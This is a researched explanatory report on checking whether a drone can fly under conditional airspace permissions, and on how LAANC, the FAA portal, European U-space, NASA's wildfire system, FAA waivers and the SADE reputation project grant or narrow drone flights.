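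A power model's errors can grow when a drone stops flying in straight lines. *ARENA* (2025) fitted a power model for its power-line inspection planner to 42 short flights at a constant 2 m/s, each in a different direction. The mean error was 11 W, or 0.97% of the drone's full power range, but overestimates and underestimates cancel in this mean, and the errors had a spread of 118 W. On two complete inspection routes, the mean absolute errors were 6.6% and 14% of the power range.

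The survey drone can tolerate errors of this size. If every leg of the ten-leg plan took 14% more power than predicted, the flight would use the equivalent of 923 seconds of endurance, still under 1,050. *Online Prediction of Battery Discharge and Estimation of Parasitic Loads*, earlier research on electric aircraft, concluded more generally that even highly uncertain battery predictions can support a confident verdict on a flight plan. The verdict becomes doubtful only when the predicted reserve is close to the minimum.

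### Wind and the way out

Wind along the legs can lengthen a flight even when the drone has a tailwind on half of them. At an airspeed of 10 m/s in a 4 m/s wind, a drone takes 100 seconds to fly a 600 m leg into the wind and 43 seconds to fly one with the wind behind it, so the two legs take 143 seconds instead of the 120 they would take in still air. In general, a wind of speed w along the route multiplies the time of a round trip at airspeed v by 1/(1 − w²/v²).

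With seven legs, the starting end also matters. If the drone starts into the wind, it flies four slow legs and three fast ones, and the survey takes about 709 seconds, which uses up nearly all the margin. If it starts from the other end, it flies three slow legs and the survey takes about 651 seconds, so the software can save almost a minute by choosing that end. The drone could also speed up to hold 10 m/s over the ground, which would help it meet the deadline but use more energy.

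Forecasts give only a rough picture of the wind. The service that Thompson and colleagues used produced a forecast for the Dallas–Fort Worth area every 15 minutes on a 100 m grid and left out gusts. *GeoWind2Plan* (2026) plans energy-saving routes through cities using predicted three-dimensional wind. Its energy model also leaves out gusts, brief turbulence and battery chemistry. The study used this model both to plan the routes and to score them, so the comparison measures the value of a wind forecast but does not test the accuracy of the energy figures.

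The drone also needs somewhere to land at every stage of the flight. In Taye and colleagues' system, when the predicted voltage falls too low, the software picks the nearest of a set of emergency landing sites, then checks whether the drone can reach it. If that site is upwind, a more distant one downwind may take less energy to reach. The conditions can also put a landing site out of bounds. If the survey drone's only safe field is in the eastern half, the operator should raise this with the controller before take-off.

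Reachability analysis is a more thorough method that computes every position the drone could reach from its current state, given its dynamics. *PRREACH* (2025) uses it to calculate risk over all feasible paths, and adjusts the drone's steering as little as possible to keep the risk within a bound, for instance by turning away from densely populated areas.

Planning for the return before departure appears to work better than reacting later. *Energy-Aware Wind-Resilient Routing for Truck-Assisted Multi-UAV Delivery under Wind Uncertainty* (2026) describes a planner for delivery drones that keeps an energy margin for the return trip. About 92% of its missions succeeded, and more than 75% succeeded when the researchers halved the battery budget. With most of the competing methods, drones often flew close to or beyond the point where they could return safely, and replanning in response to the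 wind did not guarantee a return.

### Is the flight still worth making?

A flight can satisfy every limit and still not give the customer what they need. Flying seven legs leaves a strip more than 100 m wide without photographs. That may be fine for a farmer sampling a crop, but a builder who needs one complete map might have to pay for a second visit anyway.

Software can't work out from the route how much of the area a flight must cover to succeed. The operator has to state a minimum beforehand, such as 80% of the offered area, and the check then compares the plan with it. With that minimum, the survey drone fails because its plan covers only 64%. Without a stated minimum, the software would treat any flight as a success, including one that photographs a single strip.

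### How certain does the answer need to be?

So far the check has treated the flight time as a single number. A better version estimates the chance of keeping each limit. Fowler, Er and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-SPECT*, do this for a drone that recharges on a ground vehicle. The algorithm takes the mean and variance of the time for each stretch of the route and adds them up. The chance of finishing within the time available, t, is then approximately

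P = Φ((t − μ)/σ)

where μ is the expected total time and σ its standard deviation. For the survey drone, t is 720 seconds. Suppose the time for each 60-second leg has a standard deviation of 6 seconds, the same proportion that Fowler and colleagues used in their tests. The answer depends heavily on whether delays on different legs are independent, as their algorithm assumes, or whether one cause, such as a weak motor, slows every leg alike.

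| Legs | Expected time | Chance of finishing in 720 s, independent delays | Chance of finishing in 720 s, shared delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 600 s | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 670 s | 99.8% | 85% |
| 9 | 740 s | 13% | 36% |

An operator who wants a 99% chance of meeting the deadline would fly eight legs if delays on each leg are independent, but only seven if the legs share the same delays. The crude 10% margin also gave seven.

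In simulation, PRO-SPECT was more conservative than necessary. With the acceptable risk of running out of energy set at 10%, between 0.6% and 1.8% of missions failed. A planner with fixed margins did worse at high risk settings. About 90% of its missions failed when the acceptable risk was 50% and there were 100 points to visit. All these tests used independent travel times, so they don't show how PRO-SPECT would perform in a wind that slows the whole flight.

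More careful planning takes more computing time. On a single processor core, PRO-SPECT took about 8 seconds to plan a mission of 25 points and about 47 minutes for 100, while the fixed-margin planner took at most about half a second. A controller with live traffic cannot wait 47 minutes for a reply. A survey of ten legs is much simpler, but software for complicated routes may have to use fixed margins to answer in time.

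The drone must stay within all its limits at once, and the same gust can push it sideways, slow it down and drain its battery. Because the risks are connected, multiplying the chances of meeting each limit can give the wrong answer. Adding the chances of breaking each limit gives a safe upper bound on the chance of breaking any of them. If the chances of breaking the time, area, height and energy limits are each 0.25%, the chance of breaking at least one is no more than 1%, however the causes are connected.

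The threshold for accepting a flight is a policy choice. At 95%, up to one in twenty accepted flights could break a limit, which would be hard to defend if the controller plans to send a helicopter through the block at 10:12. The operator loses money when the software declines a flight, but other airspace users bear much of the risk when it wrongly accepts one, so there is a good case for the regulator or the controller to set the threshold.

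### What the calculation leaves out

The check covers only what the software represents about the drone and its surroundings, and the most obvious gap is other aircraft. *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) estimates the extra energy needed to avoid them. It simulates 10 to 60 electric air taxis at a time crossing a circle with a radius of 10 nautical miles, all at the same height. Each aircraft changes its course or speed when it predicts a conflict.

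Over about 72,000 crossings, the median increase in energy use was below 1.5% at every traffic level. Even in the heaviest traffic, 95% of flights used no more than 5.3% extra energy, but the worst case was 44%. Zongo and Wei also trained a neural network to predict the extra energy before the crossing. Its average error was 1 percentage point, but it explained only 22% of the variation, because nobody can know in advance which aircraft will get in the way. Its prediction ranges were wider than necessary, since those meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained 98%. The results cover cruising flight only, and nobody has compared the power model with flight tests.

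Avoiding traffic would probably affect the survey drone's schedule more than its energy reserve. Hovering for two minutes while a helicopter passed would use all 120 seconds of slack in the seven-leg plan.

Wrong inputs are harder to notice than missing ones. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) describes a test of a drone's guidance software on a simulated aircraft. During the run, the simulated battery monitor reported no remaining capacity, while the charge figure in the planning model stayed at 100%. The two also gave different figures for energy used, 58.5 and 9.75 watt-hours. The guidance software did not use battery limits in its decisions, so the flight continued. A feasibility check that relied on the frozen charge reading would approve any flight a full battery could complete, whatever the actual charge.

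The Potomac collision involved a similar problem with height. The helicopter's altimeter probably read low, so any check that relied on it would have shown the helicopter below its ceiling. To detect such an error, the software needs a second measurement from a different kind of sensor, because repeating the calculation with the same reading would give the same result. It also needs a rule against accepting limits when its inputs are old, frozen or in conflict.

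### How airliners answer

Airliners already run part of this check. The flight management computer, which holds the route and the aircraft's performance data, can accept a required time of arrival at a given point. It predicts the arrival time from the route, the wind forecast and the permitted range of speeds, and chooses a speed that meets the target. If no permitted speed meets it, the computer alerts the crew, who tell the controller. Thompson and colleagues cite work that applied the same kind of constraint to a multi-rotor air taxi, using software that searched for an on-time, energy-efficient arrival.

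Crews can also reply by text, through controller–pilot data link communications. When a controller sends an instruction, such as to cross a point at a stated time, the crew answers WILCO ("will comply"), UNABLE, or STANDBY to ask for more time. Standard phrases let the crew give weather or aircraft performance as the reason for their answer. The controller can also ask when an aircraft could accept a certain level, and the crew can reply with a time.

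In the version of controller-pilot data link used over Europe, the aircraft's equipment automatically confirms that a message has arrived, and the crew sends WILCO ("will comply") only after deciding to accept the instruction. A drone should check whether it can meet the conditions after confirming receipt and before sending WILCO.

In February 2012, on a flight from Toulouse to Copenhagen and Stockholm, an Airbus A320 test aircraft and the control centres agreed by data link on a time for it to reach a point before arrival. The flight computer then controlled the speed to meet that time. A trial with one aircraft can show that the exchange works, but not how often ordinary flights would meet their times.

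### Accept, propose or decline

The drone's side can accept the offer if a worthwhile flight passes every test with enough certainty. If seven legs are enough for the operator, the survey drone can accept the offer unchanged. It could also give back some airspace, since seven legs with a 10 m margin need a block only about 190 m wide.

If the operator needs the whole half-square, the software can calculate which change to the limits would make the flight possible. Fifteen minutes at 60 m looks like the natural request, but with the 5 m height buffer the survey needs eleven legs and 880 seconds, which leaves only 20 seconds to spare. Each of these proposals covers the whole half-square and keeps back a tenth of the time:

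| Proposal to the controller | Planned flight |
|---|---|
| 17 minutes, ceiling 60 m | 11 legs, 880 s |
| 12 minutes, ceiling 95 m | 7 legs at 90 m, 600 s |
| 12 minutes now and 8 minutes later, ceiling 60 m | 7 legs, then 4 legs, 600 s and 390 s |

It makes sense for the drone's side to send more than one proposal because it does not know which limit matters most to the controller. If helicopters cross above the site, the controller may be unable to allow the higher ceiling but may have no difficulty allowing five more minutes.

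There is little research on drones that make such proposals. The closest work, *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026), describes a drone that treats a person's spoken, gestured or on-screen commands as requests. The software checks each request against the terrain, nearby drones, the drone's flight limits and the reliability of its own information. If a movement would be unsafe, the software shortens it step by step along the same path until it finds a safe version, and rejects the request if there is none. In tests with a simulated drone, the prototype halted or limited movements when the researchers put obstacles in the way. The model does not yet account for wind, satellite-navigation drift or communication delays.

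Nelson and colleagues let the drone shorten a movement without asking. A drone under a conditional authorisation can likewise fly fewer legs without asking, because the flight stays inside limits that the controller has already approved. If the drone needs more time or a higher ceiling, it has to wait for the controller's agreement, and by then the controller may have offered the airspace to someone else.

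If no acceptable flight exists under any limits the controller is likely to grant, the software should decline and give the reason. The controller can respond to "not enough time" by offering more time, but no change to the limits will help if the reason is "battery reading unreliable".

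## Which permission decisions does software make, and which go to a person?

Software now gives the first answer to most American requests to fly a small drone near an airport, but it cannot offer a shorter time or a lower ceiling. In other systems, a company, a clerk or a supervisor at the scene decides, and some of them can offer a narrower permission. This matters because a drone's counter-proposal is useful only if the recipient can answer with more than yes or no.

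### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, MIT engineers studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, ranked the ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer lists the options, narrows them down or recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. The person's part shrinks further until, at level 10, the computer acts without involving anyone.

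Level 5 is known as management by consent because the software acts only after a person agrees, and level 6 as management by exception because it acts unless a person objects. If software works out the 12-minute, 60 m offer to the survey drone, at level 5 the offer waits on the controller's screen for approval, whereas at level 6 the software sends it after, say, 30 seconds unless the controller stops it.

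The two levels are next to each other on the scale, but a controller who is too busy to look delays the drone under consent and approves every offer by default under exception. In the second case, the record looks the same as if the controller had checked each offer.

Granting permission also involves several tasks, which can be automated to different degrees. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers choose a level of automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Software could collect the drone's request, check it for conflicts and send the reply, while the controller decides whether to approve the request. The three researchers were wary of automating the choice of action where mistakes have serious consequences, partly because people who stop making decisions tend to lose track of the situation.

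The drone regulators' group JARUS also uses the name "manage by exception", but for its automation level 4, where a person steps in only after an alert. The person has less to monitor, but gets no alert if the software fails to detect an error.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has another scale, for systems that use machine learning. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 the two work as a team, and at level 3 the system decides and acts largely on its own. EASA divides level 3 according to whether a person can override the system. Whether a person can override it also matters for permission software, although much of that software uses no machine learning and only compares a requested height with a number in a table.

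### The American map

American operators usually request permission to fly in airspace near an airport through the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC), which the FAA runs with private service suppliers. Before LAANC, FAA staff processed every request by hand. After rules for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016, a backlog of tens of thousands of requests soon built up. The average wait reached 104 days, according to the FAA's *Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC) Concept of Operations* (2020).

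LAANC relies on grid maps that air traffic facilities draw of the airspace around their airports. Each square has a maximum height, which may be zero. An operator uses a supplier's app to mark an area and enter a height, a date, a start time and a duration. The supplier's software checks the request against the map, the airspace boundaries and any temporary restrictions. If the height is at or below the map's maximum and nothing else forbids the flight, the software approves it within seconds and sends a record to the FAA.

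On Sheridan and Verplank's scale this is about level 7, since the software acts and then informs people. But staff at the facility made the important decision earlier, when they chose the height for each square, and the suppliers' software applies that decision to every ordinary flight there. The FAA states that using the maps does not delegate its authority to the suppliers.

The FAA wanted this because it receives so many requests. In the fiscal year to September 2025, commercial operators sent 561,351 requests through LAANC, 18.7% more than the year before, according to the FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, a filing on the paperwork its drone rules create. Recreational flyers made about another 200,000. The filing forecasts 838,597 LAANC requests for fiscal 2026 and over a million for fiscal 2028.

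Commercial operators sent another 39,929 requests through the FAA's web portal, DroneZone, where staff review each one. That is about one commercial request in 15, and the share that reaches a person is higher because some LAANC requests also need review. For fiscal 2026 the FAA expects to need 26.5 full-time-equivalent staff for about 43,000 portal requests, or roughly 1,600 per person. At that rate, it would need more than 500 people to review a year's LAANC requests by hand. The true number would be lower because the portal receives the harder cases, but even a fraction of 500 would be a large increase in staff.

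Every LAANC authorisation holds only under stated conditions. The FAA's sample text sets an area, a time window and a maximum height, and the operator may not add the height of a building to that maximum. If the drone loses its radio link or satellite positioning, it must return to a predetermined place within the area and land. The operator must name a person whom air traffic staff can reach by telephone throughout the flight. The FAA can cancel the authorisation at any time.

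The operator requests the limits on place, time and height. The software can accept them or not, but it can't return tighter ones. The published map partly makes up for this by showing operators in advance the height up to which the software will approve a request. If the map gives 200 ft (about 61 m) over the survey site, the software immediately approves a request for 60 m, while a request for 120 m needs a manager's approval.

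The same operator could also request an hour, which is more time than the controller in the example offered. At a flying height of 55 m, covering the whole 600 m square takes 22 legs, flown as two 880-second flights with a battery change between them. LAANC's listed checks cover maps and restrictions but not other drones' authorisations, so a longer request doesn't take airspace from anyone. Two operators can have permission for the same block at the same time, and their remote pilots have to keep the drones apart by watching them.

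### Asking for more than the map allows

A commercial operator who wants to fly above the map's figure, up to 400 ft, can ask for "further coordination". LAANC sends the request to the facility's air traffic manager, along with any safety justification the operator attached. These requests rose by 25.3% in fiscal 2025, after the FAA improved the software so that operators no longer had to use the portal for some of them. Recreational flyers can't use this option.

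Under the FAA's *Low Altitude Authorization Notification Capability*, the manager can only "APPROVE" or "DENY" a request. A manager who denies a request may pick a reason from a prepared list but doesn't have to, and the operator must then submit a new request. According to the FAA's design document, "There is no explicit negotiation process". Facilities may not contact operators directly to process these requests, so the manager can't call to suggest a lower height.

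In that document's example, a contractor wants to survey a golf course from 100 ft, about a mile from the airport at Easton, Maryland, where the map's figure is 0 ft. The request goes to a person, who denies it five days later. The operator then considers flying no higher than 10 ft, and the golf course looks into using a cherry picker.

Yes-or-no answers are quick to give but can lead to more requests. Suppose a manager would accept 300 ft in a square mapped at 200 ft. An operator who asks for 400 ft gets a denial and has to guess whether 350 ft would be accepted, and the manager has to read the next request too. A reply of "300 ft" would settle it in one exchange. The argument for the present design is that it keeps managers from bargaining with hundreds of drone operators. IFATCA, the controllers' federation, raised a similar concern when it warned that drone requests would distract its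 members.

The person who answers requests is the facility's manager, not the controller talking to aircraft. After an automatic approval, or after approving a higher flight, the manager or authorised staff judge whether the controller needs to know. This limits distractions for the controller, but the controller may be unaware of a drone flying legally nearby. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on whether the facility set the map heights low enough.

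### The manual portal

Unlike LAANC, FAA staff who process portal requests can choose which height to approve. The FAA's *Processing of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Requests* (2023) gives the example of a commercial operator who asks for 300 ft where the map allows 200 ft. Staff consult the facility. If it agrees, they approve 300 ft and add any provisions it asks for. If it doesn't, they change the height in the request to 200 ft, approve that, and record the reason. For a recreational flyer, they change the height to 200 ft without consulting the facility.

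Staff also cut the time requested. An operator who asks for several days at an airport that uses LAANC normally receives only the first, unless the flights serve a planned project with fixed dates, such as construction work. First responders are exempt from this single-day policy. Staff refuse oversized areas instead of trimming them, presumably because they can't tell which part the operator needs. For example, they refuse a request for all the controlled airspace around a LAANC airport and tell the operator to specify a point and a radius. They also refuse a request in a square mapped at 0 ft if the facility doesn't agree to it.

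The slow, manual route can produce conditional approvals, while the fast one gives only a yes or a no. But once the facility has declined 300 ft, offering 200 ft instead takes no judgement. LAANC could calculate that offer immediately and let the operator accept it or wait for a manager's review.

Asking whether the lower height suits the operator would also improve the portal, where staff approve it without checking. Neither the manual nor the automatic route includes a feasibility check. A human operator who receives a useless permission can stay on the ground, but software that treats any approval as a signal to take off would fly a survey that can't succeed. An approval narrower than the request should therefore trigger a new feasibility check on the drone's side.

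### In Europe, the service supplier decides

The European rules for U-space give more of the decision to private companies. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021), each member state decides where to establish U-space airspace, assesses the risks there, and sets the performance that drones need and the conditions they fly under. A certified service supplier then authorises each flight, and must "indicate the allowed UAS flight authorisation deviation thresholds". These state how far the drone can depart from its plan before it counts as breaking it. (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system.)

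In the United States, the supplier's software compares the requested height with the facility's map, and the FAA gives permission. In Europe, the supplier itself authorises the flight. It accepts a complete and correct request if the flight doesn't overlap in space and time with any flight already authorised in the same U-space airspace, and it also checks for airspace restrictions. Police, medical, search-and-rescue and similar flights have priority, and suppliers otherwise process requests in the order they arrive.

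The operator first obtains the authorisation and then, when ready to fly, asks the supplier to activate it. The operator may start only after the supplier confirms the activation. This gives the supplier a second chance to stop a flight if something has changed since it approved the plan.

Suppliers must keep checking authorisations against new restrictions and information from air traffic control about crewed aircraft, particularly any that may be in an emergency. They must update or withdraw an authorisation if necessary. The operator must comply with changes at any stage of the flight, and request a new authorisation if the drone can't stay within its thresholds.

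The regulation allows a supplier that can't grant the request as filed to propose an alternative, but doesn't require it to. In the survey example, another drone is using the eastern half of the site, so the supplier could offer the western half now or the whole site 20 minutes later. This is the closest any of these systems comes to the exchange of proposals that a feasibility check makes possible. The regulation doesn't specify how the operator should answer or how long the supplier must keep the alternative open.

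The article on flight authorisation gives no figure for the deviation thresholds, so the supplier has to avoid setting them so tight that they produce constant alerts or so loose that flights must be kept further apart. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for U-space* (2024) also leaves each state to define how much risk is acceptable, because there is too little experience with drone operations to set common figures. EASA adds that a state might accept more mid-air collisions than in crewed aviation, since a collision between two drones kills nobody in the air, but it asks states to allow for the people on the ground whom a collision over a town could kill.

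Controllers don't approve individual drones in U-space airspace, but where that airspace lies inside controlled airspace, they can shrink or shift it to make room for crewed aircraft. The rules call this dynamic airspace reconfiguration. Some local authorities want U-space to be more separate from air traffic control (ATC). In slides from a December 2025 meeting, the City of Helsinki argued that "U-space must break from legacy of ATC" and that cities should help design it (EUROCONTROL, 2025).

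### How far U-space has come

Europe has been slow to put these rules into service. The Commission adopted the regulation in April 2021, but the airspace that Italy's civil aviation authority, ENAC, calls Europe's first operational U-space opened only on 1 January 2026, at San Salvo on the Adriatic coast (Avion Tourism, *ENAC launches the first European U-Space*, 2025). It serves experimental and emergency flights. Amazon had planned drone deliveries there but dropped the project before the airspace opened.

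Few companies can provide U-space services. Unmanned Airspace's *A UTM/U-space milestone* reports that ANRA Technologies was the first supplier to receive a certificate from EASA itself. On 25 November 2026 ENAC announced a certificate for STRADAai, which it described as the second supplier certified in Italy and the fourth in Europe. LSDI's *Droni, ENAC certifica STRADAai per i servizi U-Space* (2026) notes that the announcement opened no new U-space areas or routes. With so few suppliers and areas, there is little evidence yet on how often suppliers refuse flights or whether they then offer alternatives.

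The Netherlands has moved towards automatic permission before the full system is in place. Since 26 November 2026, commercial drones have been able to fly over much of the port of Rotterdam without a controller's clearance or continuous radio contact, according to PortNews' *Drones no longer need air traffic control clearance across much of Rotterdam* (2026). Operators register the area they want with the port's Airspace Centre through a web application or a direct data connection. The system, Pre U-Space, confirms flights in the order requests arrive and accepts requests until shortly before take-off.

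The Dutch rules divide the airspace into zones according to how much a person needs to be involved. Pre U-Space doesn't cover the two zones closest to Rotterdam The Hague Airport. In one of those, and in another zone type, drones within 30 m of a building or other obstacle need no clearance or radio contact, but their operators must still file a flight plan. This exemption makes sense because helicopters and light aircraft rarely fly that close to structures. The reform covers the controlled airspace around five civilian airports, and the Dutch air traffic control organisation hopes it will reduce its controllers' workload.

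### Where a person still approves each flight

NASA built its portable system, which it tested in California, for use at wildfires. Firefighting aircraft drop water and retardant close to the ground, often in smoke, and a supervisor directs them, sometimes while circling overhead. Plans change with the fire, so nobody could map safe heights a year ahead as an airport can.

In NASA's system, software could send back a badly placed flight volume, but only the human approver could let a drone fly. LAANC's software can approve flights on its own, but it sends commercial requests above the map height to a person.

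Requiring both a software check and a human check is safer if the person notices problems that the software misses, such as a volume of airspace that is clear of other flights but downwind of a retardant drop. If the person only repeats what the screen shows, the human check adds delay but little safety. One way to test the human check would be to count the volumes that the software passed and the approver refused with good reason.

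The approver also provided a radio fallback when the data link wasn't running. One person on a radio can do this for a few drones at a fire, but not for the thousands of requests LAANC handles each day.

Requests to fly drones in American military airspace also involve a person, because the FAA's order requires staff to coordinate them through a military representative. The FAA's 2020 design document listed authorisations in military-controlled airspace as a function that LAANC might add later.

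Britain needs its own rules because it left the EU's aviation system before the European regulation was introduced. To fly in the restricted zone around a protected British aerodrome, a drone operator generally needs permission from the aerodrome's air traffic control unit or, if none is operating, from its flight information service or the aerodrome operator. Software can pass on the request, but a person has to answer it unless the Government adopts the Law Commission's recommendation on drone traffic management.

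### Standing approvals for long-range flights

LAANC serves small drones that generally stay within the remote pilot's sight. To fly beyond that, an American operator first needs a standing approval from the FAA. People make that decision, and they negotiate with the operator.

The FAA's order describes the process for one such approval, a waiver of the rule that pilots must see and avoid other aircraft. The operator sends a description of the airspace, the drone, the hazards, and what happens if the radio link fails. Several FAA offices review it, the operator gives a presentation, and the reviewers then have five business days to send questions. They can approve a method already in use, ask for changes, call a panel to discuss serious concerns, or reject the method and explain why. If they ask for changes, the operator can revise the application and resubmit it.

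Some of these waivers carry limits that software could check. Police and fire crews can obtain one that lets them briefly fly a drone out of sight to protect human life in an emergency. The drone must stay within 1,500 ft of the pilot, no more than 50 ft above the nearest obstacle and no more than 400 ft to the side of it. The pilot must bring it back within sight as soon as practical.

Section 927 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 allows the FAA to waive any of its regulations for a drone operation. Its existing waiver power covered only some regulations, so drone operators often had to petition for exemptions. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026) describes the notice of 1 April 2026 in which the FAA explained how it would use the new power. Applicants have to show that the flight would not adversely affect safety, or that it would be as safe as flying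 under the rule, but they don't have to show that it benefits the public.

An operation can qualify by meeting just one of the FAA's four considerations, which include flights with little effect on the public, infrequent flights of high value such as disaster relief, and kinds of operation without precedent. The broad wording gives officials a lot of room for judgement, which is useful for unusual flights but makes outcomes hard to predict. In November 2026 the FAA used this route to approve a flight by the drone company Skyways from Louisiana to a Shell oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approves Long-Range Drone Flight to Offshore Oil Platform*).

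Waivers suit occasional flights, and the FAA has proposed a general rule, Part 108, for routine ones. Under the version published in August 2025, an operator would hold a permit or certificate, obtain FAA approval for the area it flies in, and use approved data services to plan flights clear of other drones. Software would then make most decisions about individual flights, within limits that FAA staff had approved for the whole operation.

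The final rule was still under review on 3 December 2026. The FAA missed the September 2024 date for the proposal by almost a year, according to AVweb.

In certain circumstances, the most disputed provision of the proposal would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically to yield to drones flying under Part 108. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, aircraft in class B or C airspace, and flights over the most densely populated areas. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on this provision.

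A standing approval works only if something else keeps the drone away from other traffic once it is flying. A pilot expected to yield has to spot a small drone by eye, which is unlikely to happen in time, according to IFATCA's guidance. The proposal would also require drones flying beyond sight to detect and avoid other aircraft. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had not set out specific actions, such as clear roles or technical milestones, to move towards two-way communication between drones and other aircraft.

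### When nobody answers

Each system also needs a rule for requests that get no answer, and that rule can matter as much as whether a person or software decides. In LAANC, a request to fly above the map height expires three hours before the planned start if the manager hasn't answered it. Under the FAA's 2020 design, requests expired 24 hours ahead. The later deadline gives managers longer to reply, but a survey crew may have driven to the site before it learns that it can't fly. In U-space, an operator who asks for activation and hears nothing must stay on the ground.

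A facility can rescind any LAANC authorisation, but the system does not cancel it until the operator acknowledges the message. Until then, the permission stays in force even though the facility has decided that the drone should not be there. If no acknowledgement comes, or time is short, staff may telephone the operator.

The telephone is an adequate backup when one person is flying one drone within sight. It would work less well for a company whose software runs dozens of flights, because the named contact might have to work out which drone the caller means. Such an operator would need a direct data link to the aircraft, and a rule that the drone leaves or lands if it cannot confirm that its permission still stands. That rule would again treat silence as refusal, but a drone that lands whenever its connection drops creates other risks.

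### The systems compared

FAA portal staff, U-space suppliers and FAA waiver reviewers can all grant an operator less than it requested, but only the first two do so for individual flights. LAANC either approves or denies a request at every stage, whether software or a manager decides.

| System | Who sets the limits | Who grants permission | Who can withdraw it | What a refused operator can do | Can it offer narrower limits? |
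|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAANC, up to the map height | The local air traffic facility, in its map | Software, on the FAA's authority | The facility | Change the request or, for commercial flights above the map height, ask for review | No |
| LAANC, above the map height | The operator, up to 400 ft | The facility's air traffic manager | The facility | File a new request | No |
| FAA web portal | The facility's map, plus any provisions it adds | FAA staff | The FAA | File a new request | Yes, for height and number of days |
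| U-space | The member state, with deviation thresholds from the supplier | A certified service supplier | The supplier | Take up an alternative, if the supplier proposes one, or file again | Yes, but suppliers need not |
| NASA's wildfire test system | The people managing the airspace | A human approver, after a software check | The people managing the airspace | Submit a new plan | Not through the software |
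| FAA waiver for flight beyond sight | The operator proposes them and the FAA reviews them | FAA specialists | The FAA | Discuss the concerns and revise the application | Yes, through negotiation |

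## Can software judge whether a particular drone should be let in?

LAANC gives the same answer to a well-kept drone with an experienced pilot as to a damaged one with a beginner, because its software checks only where, when and how high the operator wants to fly. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Engineering Fair and Equitable Software Systems for Managing Low-Altitude Airspace Authorizations*, describe two flights of the same six-rotor drone that a map check could not distinguish. On the first, the pilot ignored interference shortly after take-off. A few minutes later the drone left its autonomous mode without any command, climbed rapidly and oscillated so badly that it almost crashed. A few days later a second pilot flew the same drone, although it was out of service and nobody had repaired it. Similar interference occurred and the drone crashed.

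The FAA's plans for drone traffic management consider more than where a drone will fly. An operator files a performance authorisation request that documents its aircraft, ground equipment, staff and maintenance, and a team of safety analysts reviews it by hand. The review is slow, and many flights still go ahead on the operator's own declaration that it complies with the rules.

### One request, from application to record

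The Safety-Aware Drone Ecosystem (SADE) is a research project that aims to automate this judgement. Its goal is to create zones of congested or sensitive airspace that only trusted drones can enter, according to CCL's *SADE*, a page from a Notre Dame computing lab. *SADE Zone (NASA ULI)* describes a system that grants, denies or conditionally approves each request. Jane Cleland-Huang of the University of Notre Dame leads the project, with partners at Iowa State, Saint Louis, DePaul and the University of Texas at El Paso. NASA selected it for funding in 2023.

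If the survey drone's site lay inside such a zone, the drone's software would automatically send a request describing the planned flight. According to the University of Notre Dame's *SADE Project Overview*, the drone would also give the program that manages the zone permission to fetch the drone's reputation profile from a certifying authority. SADE builds this profile from data from the drone's earlier flights.

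Many operators will dislike this, because flight data can show where a company works and who its customers are. University of Notre Dame's *TC1-Automated Permission Authorization Requests* predicts that operators will resist monitoring that feels invasive, even if it happens only in busy areas. The project would encrypt the records and let each organisation see only the information it needs for its current task. For the survey drone, the manager might ask whether it has flown for 14 minutes in similar wind without a fault, and receive a yes or no instead of a list of past sites. Someone still has to decide what information is necessary, and weighing more factors is a reason to request more.

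The zone manager then builds a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that this drone can complete this flight safely in today's conditions. The manager can grant the request, deny it, or admit the drone on probation, with flight constraints, extra monitoring or both. On probation, the survey drone might have to stay over the western half of the site, away from houses, and report its position throughout.

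Probation is a form of conditional authorisation, but SADE sets its limits because of doubts about the drone. In the earlier example, the controller cut the height and time because of other traffic, so the operator could usefully propose a different height or time. Under probation, the operator could answer the doubts with evidence, such as proof of a repair, but offering to fly five minutes less might not help.

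The hardest question of fairness is how to treat a drone with no record, because a newcomer can't earn trust inside the zone if only trusted drones can enter. One answer is probation, which lets newcomers build a record under closer watch. The project also plans a "proving ground" for bringing new drones into the system, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Technical Challenges*.

How long should probation last? A short clean record proves little. If a drone has flown n similar, independent flights without a serious fault, the highest fault rate p that remains plausible at the 95% level satisfies

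(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Thirty clean flights rule out only fault rates above about one in ten flights, and ruling out rates above one in a hundred takes about 300. A drone with 30 clean flights therefore deserves little more confidence than a new one. One serious fault in a short record is much more informative, so reputation is probably more useful for identifying bad drones than for certifying good ones.

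When the survey drone leaves the zone, SADE examines its flight log for anomalies, such as an unexpected change of mode or severe vibration. It uses them to update the reputation profile and to show the operator what to repair before the next flight. The log of the six-rotor drone's first flight would have contained the mode change and the oscillation, so the manager could have refused the second pilot or asked how the operator had fixed the problem.

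Once access depends on reputation, operators have a reason to manipulate their records. SADE stores these records on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed to make later changes detectable. This protects a log only after it enters the ledger, so a log that was already false would stay false. The project therefore includes safeguards meant to make it difficult for operators to alter flight data before the software analyses and stores it. Beyond these safeguards, its security work covers little more than encryption and the messages between drone and zone, because the team has to keep within the cost and schedule of a three-year project.

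Operators could also cheat without altering anything. An operator with a bad record could buy a new drone and start again, unless every new drone begins on probation, which would also restrict honest beginners. Another could build up a good score on short flights over empty fields and then ask to fly over a town in a strong wind. Recording the conditions of each flight and counting only comparable flights would guard against this, but would leave fewer flights to judge by.

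### How people judged the same requests

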